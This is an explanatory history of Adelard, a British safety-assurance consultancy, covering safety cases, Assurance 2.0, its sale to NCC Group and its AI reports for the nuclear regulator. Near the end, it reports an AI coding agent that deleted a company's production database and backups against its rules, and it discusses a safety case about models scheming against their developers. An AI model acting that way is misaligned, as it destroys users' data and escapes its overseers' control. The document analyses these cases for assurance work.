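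The HSE had a similar worry about software in general. According to Adelard's *Reports*, it commissioned research from the firm on how to use existing software components in safety-related systems while complying with IEC 61508. This led to two reports in 2001 on "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP. A typical example is a commercial operating system, if the buyer has little evidence of how its developers built and tested it.

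Adelard advised including the possible failures of such a component in the hazard analysis of the whole system, then limiting the damage they could do. A developer might, for example, put the component in a "wrapper", a layer of code that checks what it does. The firm also assessed whether unimportant software could disturb important software on the same processor, for instance by overwriting its data. Its analysts first ranked the components by importance to safety and identified the data and resources they shared. They then examined the code along those paths in detail, so they spent most of their effort where a fault could do harm.

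Defence clients could buy help with writing a case as well as an outside assessment of it. For weapons, ordnance, munitions and explosives, Adelard supplied templates for safety and environmental cases, with a code of practice on how to use them. These gave project teams an outline argument to complete and reviewers a guide to what to look for. Teams still had to notice where their weapon differed from those the template was designed for.

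Adelard also sold training. From 2019 it taught CAE Blocks to managers and engineers at a site with major chemical hazards, and more than 100 people had completed the course by the time of City's submission. The firm contributed to a 2012 review of what hospitals could learn from safety cases in other industries, done for the Health Foundation, a British charity.

### Security-informed safety

Traditional safety analysis deals mainly with accidents, and its figures for equipment failures come from past experience. Two different safety devices may fail independently in an accident, but an attacker can choose the worst moment and disable both at once. In the tank example, someone who broke into the computer and raised the danger level would make the 9,200 successful tests irrelevant. Fixing a security hole can also weaken the safety evidence, because the patch resets the count of successful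 tests.

Adelard says it has worked since 2009 on "security-informed safety", which means including deliberate attacks in the safety case. A 2013 paper on the idea by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Robert Stroud was subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe".

One early job concerned the European Railway Traffic Management System (ERTMS), Europe's common signalling and train control system. City St George's, University of London lists a 2012 report by Bloomfield on a security audit of the ERTMS specification, with an analysis of attack scenarios. Auditing a specification can expose weaknesses that every product built to it would inherit, but not one manufacturer's mistakes in its own equipment. Security also needs attention separate from safety. A railway signalling system, for example, normally stops trains when it loses information, which prevents collisions, but an attacker who can block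 the information can stop trains at will without defeating the safety design. Bloomfield, Bishop and three colleagues later published the method and lessons of a security risk assessment of ERTMS-based railways.

The firm later helped write general guidance, including PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. The standards body BSI published it in 2018, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security agency, sponsored it. City, University of London credits Adelard with using CAE in developing such codes for road vehicles and railways, and with producing a model for the Civil Aviation Authority to judge the maturity of cyber security in air traffic management. City's submission describes PAS 11281 as having an impact on the British industry but gives no figures for how many companies followed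 it.

### Independence

Adelard wrote guidance on safety cases, sold software for producing them and assessed other people's systems. A brochure for ASCE lists independent safety assessment among the firm's areas of expertise (Adelard, 2022). Bloomfield and Bishop explain that independent assessment is meant to ensure that more than one person or team looks at the evidence, which guards against conflicts of interest and "blinkered views".

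The conflict of interest is clearest when a firm assesses its own system or case, as Adelard did with DUST-EXPERT, whose independent assessor was an Adelard employee. Assessing another company's case that follows Adelard's guidance is less serious because the assessor has no stake in the system, but the assessor may still miss the same problems as the case's author. Bloomfield and Littlewood's reasoning about two arguments also applies to two reviewers, in that the second adds little if both would make the same mistake.

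Some safeguards came from outside the firm. Defence and nuclear power have well-defined processes for independent assessment, according to Bloomfield and Bishop, and in nuclear power the regulator has to be satisfied as well. Industry could object to draft defence standards, and the Department of Trade and Industry traced all the comments on 00-56 through to the final text. Because ASCE supported GSN, clients who bought the tool did not have to use Adelard's notation, and by 2010 an industry consortium was working on a standard to make it easier to move cases between tools. None of these measures would prevent Adelard from assessing a case that a client had written with Adelard's own manual and software.

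## Autonomous systems, AI and the sale to NCC Group

Adelard's methods required an exact statement of what a program was supposed to do. For DUST-EXPERT, the team wrote a complete specification in VDM and compared the program's answers with it. A developer who wants software to recognise pedestrians cannot write such a specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the brightness of a camera's pixels. With machine learning, the developer instead collects many images, labels those that contain pedestrians, and uses an algorithm to adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly match the labels.

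The assessor then has no full specification to check against. Reading the code does not help much either, because the model's behaviour comes from the adjusted numbers, and no engineer chose those numbers to carry out a particular part of the design. In the talk *Assurance Cases*, Stroud (2026), one of Adelard's senior consultants, put these two difficulties first among the challenges of assuring AI.

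Machine learning affects both halves of the British approach to justifying nuclear equipment. Stroud asked what counts as good practice in developing a machine-learning model, and whether independent checks would be limited to black-box testing, which compares inputs with outputs without examining how the model produces them. Testing a model has the same limits as testing any other software, and retraining it, like repairing a program, resets the count of successful tests to zero.

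Assessors have more ways to check conventional software. At a conference in February 2026, Stroud and an engineer from EDF were due to describe how they used two commercial tools to analyse the code of industrial control systems without running it, according to Adelard's *Recent news and events*. Such tools can find errors like a variable that overflows. They might show that a pedestrian detector's program will not crash, but not that it will detect a child behind a parked car.

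Adelard studied these problems in TIGARS ("Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS"), an international research project that looked for weaknesses in how engineers justified the first generation of autonomous systems, and for new techniques to deal with them. Adelard released the project's conclusions in March 2020. The following month, the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* examined how AI developers could make claims that other people can verify. Heidy Khlaaf, a senior consultant at Adelard, was one of its many authors. In 2021 the firm produced safety case templates for autonomous systems, as it had already done for weapons.

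### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield presented a more general response in February 2021, in the conference lecture "Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto". He had developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby of SRI, an American research institute. Adelard described it as a response to the use of machine learning for major system functions, and to the older problem of producing effective assurance on time. It keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and builds each argument from one of the five CAE Blocks. The main changes are stricter rules for each step and a formal way to include doubts.

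In an example with invented figures, a developer claims that its car's pedestrian-recognition software misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. This claim rests on two smaller ones, that the software misses at most 1 in 2,000 by day and at most 1 in 200 at night. If 90% of the pedestrians the car meets appear by day, the overall rate is at most 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095, just under the claimed limit of 0.001.

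This step has the side-condition that every encounter counts as either day or night and no more than about 11% happen at night. In a town with a busy nightlife, the share might be 15%. The rate could then reach 0.00118, and the main claim could be false even though both smaller claims were true. Under Assurance 2.0, steps should be deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side-condition are. An engineer who follows this rule must therefore find out how much driving happens at night.

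A defeater is a recorded doubt about part of the case. Here a reviewer might object that the team filmed its night tests in the same streets as its training images, so the model may have learned the lighting of those streets. The defeater can have its own supporting or opposing case. Suppose the team tests the model in streets that were not in the training images. If it still misses at most 1 in 200, the team has good grounds for rejecting the objection, and later reviewers can see why. If it misses 1 in 100, the overall rate rises to 0.00145, and the developer has to improve the model or claim less, for example that the car is safe to use only by day.

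Deduction cannot cover the whole case, because no number of tests proves what will happen on the next drive. Assurance 2.0 therefore uses confirmation measures, which express how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One simple measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In the earlier tank example, a program that failed once in 10,000 demands would pass all 9,200 tests about 40% of the time, while one that failed once in 2,000 would do so only 1% of the time, so the tests distinguish well between the two. A certificate showing that the programmers had attended a course would be much weaker evidence, since programmers who write bad programs also attend courses.

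Assurance 2.0 also has "theories", which are self-contained arguments for particular assurance methods. A theory of statistical testing, for instance, could set out the conditions under which a count of successful tests supports a failure rate. Engineers could reuse it and concentrate on whether those conditions hold for their own system.

The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which Stroud defines as a state where "no credible doubts or new evidence could change the decision". That is a very demanding standard for a system that learns from examples, because someone can nearly always think of a scene that the examples did not include. The standard also depends on people's judgement of which doubts are credible. Recording defeaters makes awkward objections harder to ignore, but it does not help with objections that nobody has thought of.

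Adelard added features for Assurance 2.0 to its ASCE software in October 2022. In March 2024 it held a workshop for the American nuclear industry, as part of research that the US nuclear regulator was sponsoring on safety cases for digital control systems. Adelard suggested building on a software certification programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its invitation to the workshop, Adelard described that programme as "based on Assurance 2.0", so the claim of influence is the firm's own.

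### The sale

By the time of these events, Adelard had a new owner. NCC Group bought "substantially all of the assets" of Adelard LLP for £3 million, subject to a later adjustment for working capital, according to NCC Group's *Notes to the Financial Statements* (2022). It was a small purchase for a company with revenue of £314.8 million that year. NCC Group divided the price as follows:

| Item | £ million |
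|---|---|
| Goodwill (provisional) | 1.1 |
| Intangible assets | 1.3 |
| Right-of-use assets | 0.2 |
| Trade and other receivables | 0.9 |
| Current liabilities | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 |

Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that accountants cannot assign to identifiable assets. Intangible assets typically include software and customer relationships, and right-of-use assets are leased property or equipment. Goodwill and intangibles made up £2.4 million of the total, as expected for a consultancy that relied mainly on its staff's expertise and its reputation.

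Only about £1.0 million of the price was cash. The other £1.9 million depended on the novation of contracts and on revenue in the financial year to May 2023. The two parts add up to £2.9 million, probably because of rounding. Novation means replacing one party to a contract with another, with everyone's consent. It mattered because NCC Group was buying the partnership's assets, not the partnership itself, so Adelard's clients had to agree to deal with a new company. Making part of the price conditional protected NCC Group if clients refused, and gave the partners a reason to persuade them. The £1.9 million is discounted, meaning NCC Group reduced it slightly because it would pay later.

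NCC Group paid £1.0 million of the deferred sum in the second half of 2022, after the contracts had transferred, according to its *Preliminary unaudited results for the year ended 31 May 2023* (2023). Its balance sheet at 31 May 2023 showed another £1.0 million of contingent consideration payable, down from £1.9 million a year earlier. This was almost certainly the rest of the price for Adelard, since the earlier figure matches the sum in the sale terms. The year in which revenue counted towards the payment had just ended, so NCC Group presumably expected to pay most or all of it. The partners had therefore received about £2 million by then, but the 2023 results do not show whether NCC Group paid the last £1.0 million.

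NCC Group's 2023 results date the acquisition to 20 April 2022, but its website gives 21 April. According to the notes to its 2022 accounts, shareholders approved the deal on 20 April.

NCC Group's main stated reason for the purchase was the market for industrial control systems, which it expected to "grow strongly over the next 10 years". It already sold services for managing cyber risk and wanted to extend them to safety-critical systems. Adelard had argued since 2009 that safety cases should deal with deliberate attacks, so the two businesses' interests overlapped.

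The sellers said much less about their motives. Bloomfield called the outcome "a fantastic result for the Adelard partners" but gave no reason for selling. Azets, the firm that advised the partners, introduced them to NCC Group. Bloomfield thanked Azets's director for "finding a suitable buyer", so the partners had evidently been looking for one and probably weren't responding to an unexpected offer.

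### Leadership after the sale

Azets named only two of the people it had advised, Bloomfield and Sofia Guerra. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Sofia Guerra FREng*, Guerra led the firm's growth until the sale and pioneered the British approach to justifying digital devices for nuclear sites. In 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a report she co-wrote on choosing and assessing commercial digital equipment for nuclear power plants. She founded a new company, Themistoclea, in 2025 and is its chief executive. She had presumably left NCC Group by then, but the academy gives no date.

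Bishop was still Adelard's chief scientist in September 2022, when he presented a paper on smart devices in the British nuclear industry at a European conference. Bloomfield's position after the sale is less clear. In his 2026 talk, Stroud thanked Bloomfield, Guerra and Bishop among his colleagues "past and present", without saying which of them still worked with him.

### Tower blocks and reactors

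A coming change in the law gave Adelard a new kind of client. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The government then ordered a review of building regulations. Those responsible for higher-risk residential buildings must now maintain what Stroud called "effectively" a system safety case. Clarion Housing Group was working with Adelard on a framework for such cases by May 2021, before the sale and the passage of the Building Safety Act 2022.

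Another housing association, Gentoo, hired Adelard to help with a pilot safety case for one of its high-rise buildings. The project combined mentoring with a trial of ASCE so that Gentoo's staff could learn to write further cases themselves. Adelard announced the project in February 2024, shortly before an April deadline for safety cases and reports on higher-risk buildings. That year it also ran a forum and webinars for housing managers, including one on HAZID, a technique for identifying hazards. Its announcements describe the demand for help but do not show whether the resulting cases uncovered dangers that ordinary fire inspections had missed.

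The nuclear industry remained a main client. CINIF, the industry's shared research forum, funded the DECLARE guidance, which came out in August 2024. Stroud lists it among the firm's guidance for government and the nuclear industry.

Adelard then wrote two reports on AI for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the successor to the inspectorate that had assessed Sizewell B. ONR published them in April 2026. An earlier study for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), considered whether existing regulation suited machine learning. It suggested uses such as autonomous vehicles for cleaning up old sites and software that warns operators when safety systems are under stress.

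The first of the new reports, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), considers how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. It treats the AI as one part of an "AI-modulated system", which also includes the equipment and people around it. The assessor has to consider how much autonomy the AI has, how the system changes over time, and what happens when the AI is wrong. To cope with errors, the report discusses designing the system to tolerate them, or having another automatic system or a person supervise the AI.

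The tank example shows why the surrounding system matters. Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills the tank, and a separate conventional system closes the inlet valve if the level gets too high. If the network lets the level rise too far once a year, and the shut-off fails once in 1,000 demands, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can justify the shut-off with established methods, without explaining how the network reaches its decisions. The network still affects safety, because if it made ten such mistakes a year, the tank would overflow about once a century.

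The calculation fails if the two systems share a weakness. If both read the same sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the network will keep pumping and the shut-off will not act. Not every task allows such a simple backup. Closing a valve makes the tank safe, but a car that brakes whenever its software is uncertain may cause an accident.

Relying on human supervision is often harder to justify than relying on a valve. An operator who has watched the AI make good decisions for months may stop checking them carefully, and may have too little time to react when it makes a bad one. The report therefore covers how people interact with AI, how far they trust it, and their tendency to credit it with understanding it does not have.

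The second report is a route map for the regulator's programme of work. Its research topics include training data, human factors, computer architectures, hazard analysis and security-informed safety, according to ONR. Adelard wrote in the summary on ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* that AI technology was immature and that the plan's success would depend heavily on research by the wider nuclear and AI industries. It still expected real benefits for the industry, and in both reports it looked for conditions under which a regulator could approve the use of AI.

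### Adelard's view of AI safety cases

AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their own models. In his talk, Stroud discussed one from Google DeepMind about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim that its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme, such as acting stealthily and understanding their own situation. Stroud pointed his audience to an external review of this case and to Bloomfield's professional profile on the same slide. This suggests that Bloomfield was involved in the review.

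A safety case based on inability has an advantage over the pedestrian example, because the developer only needs to show that the model cannot do certain things, rather than specify everything it should do. But the argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, and testers can underestimate a model if they do not find the best way to draw out its abilities.

Stroud also described an April 2026 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a small company's production database and all of its volume-level backups with a single command. When the founder asked it to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. Stroud quoted a security analysis which concluded that no system should rely on an agent to confirm its own irreversible actions, because the confirmation comes from the same source as the decision. Bloomfield and Littlewood's work on paired arguments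 suggests the same conclusion.

Stroud concluded that "AI cannot be made trustworthy by AI alone". He argued that assurance is about confidence, and that confidence requires understanding. Statistical testing can provide confidence without any understanding of how a program works, but someone still has to understand the system and its surroundings to judge whether the tests resemble real use. His position is therefore reasonable, although it leaves open how much understanding is enough. He presented most of the practical problems as questions, including how to assure code that an AI has written.

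### Present ownership

Adelard was still part of NCC Group in May 2026, when Stroud gave his talk under both names, and it very probably still is in December. NCC Group has sold several businesses since it bought Adelard, but it has not announced a sale of Adelard itself. The largest business sold was Escode, which holds copies of software and data so that customers can keep working if a supplier fails. In January 2026 NCC Group agreed to sell Escode to the investment firm TDR Capital for £275 million. NCC Group's chief executive, Mike Maddison, said the sale "completes the divestment of our non-core activities", as BusinessCloud reported. The sale went through on 29 May, according to NCC Group's *Unaudited interim results*.

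NCC Group's board also considered selling the whole group, but decided to keep it on the stock market and was not in talks with any buyer, according to the company's *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review* of 11 June 2026. Guy Ellis, previously the finance director, replaced Maddison on 27 October. In *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed*, Ellis described the group as a "pure-play cyber security business" and set out plans to expand managed services and deepen relationships with clients. The announcement does not mention Adelard or safety cases.
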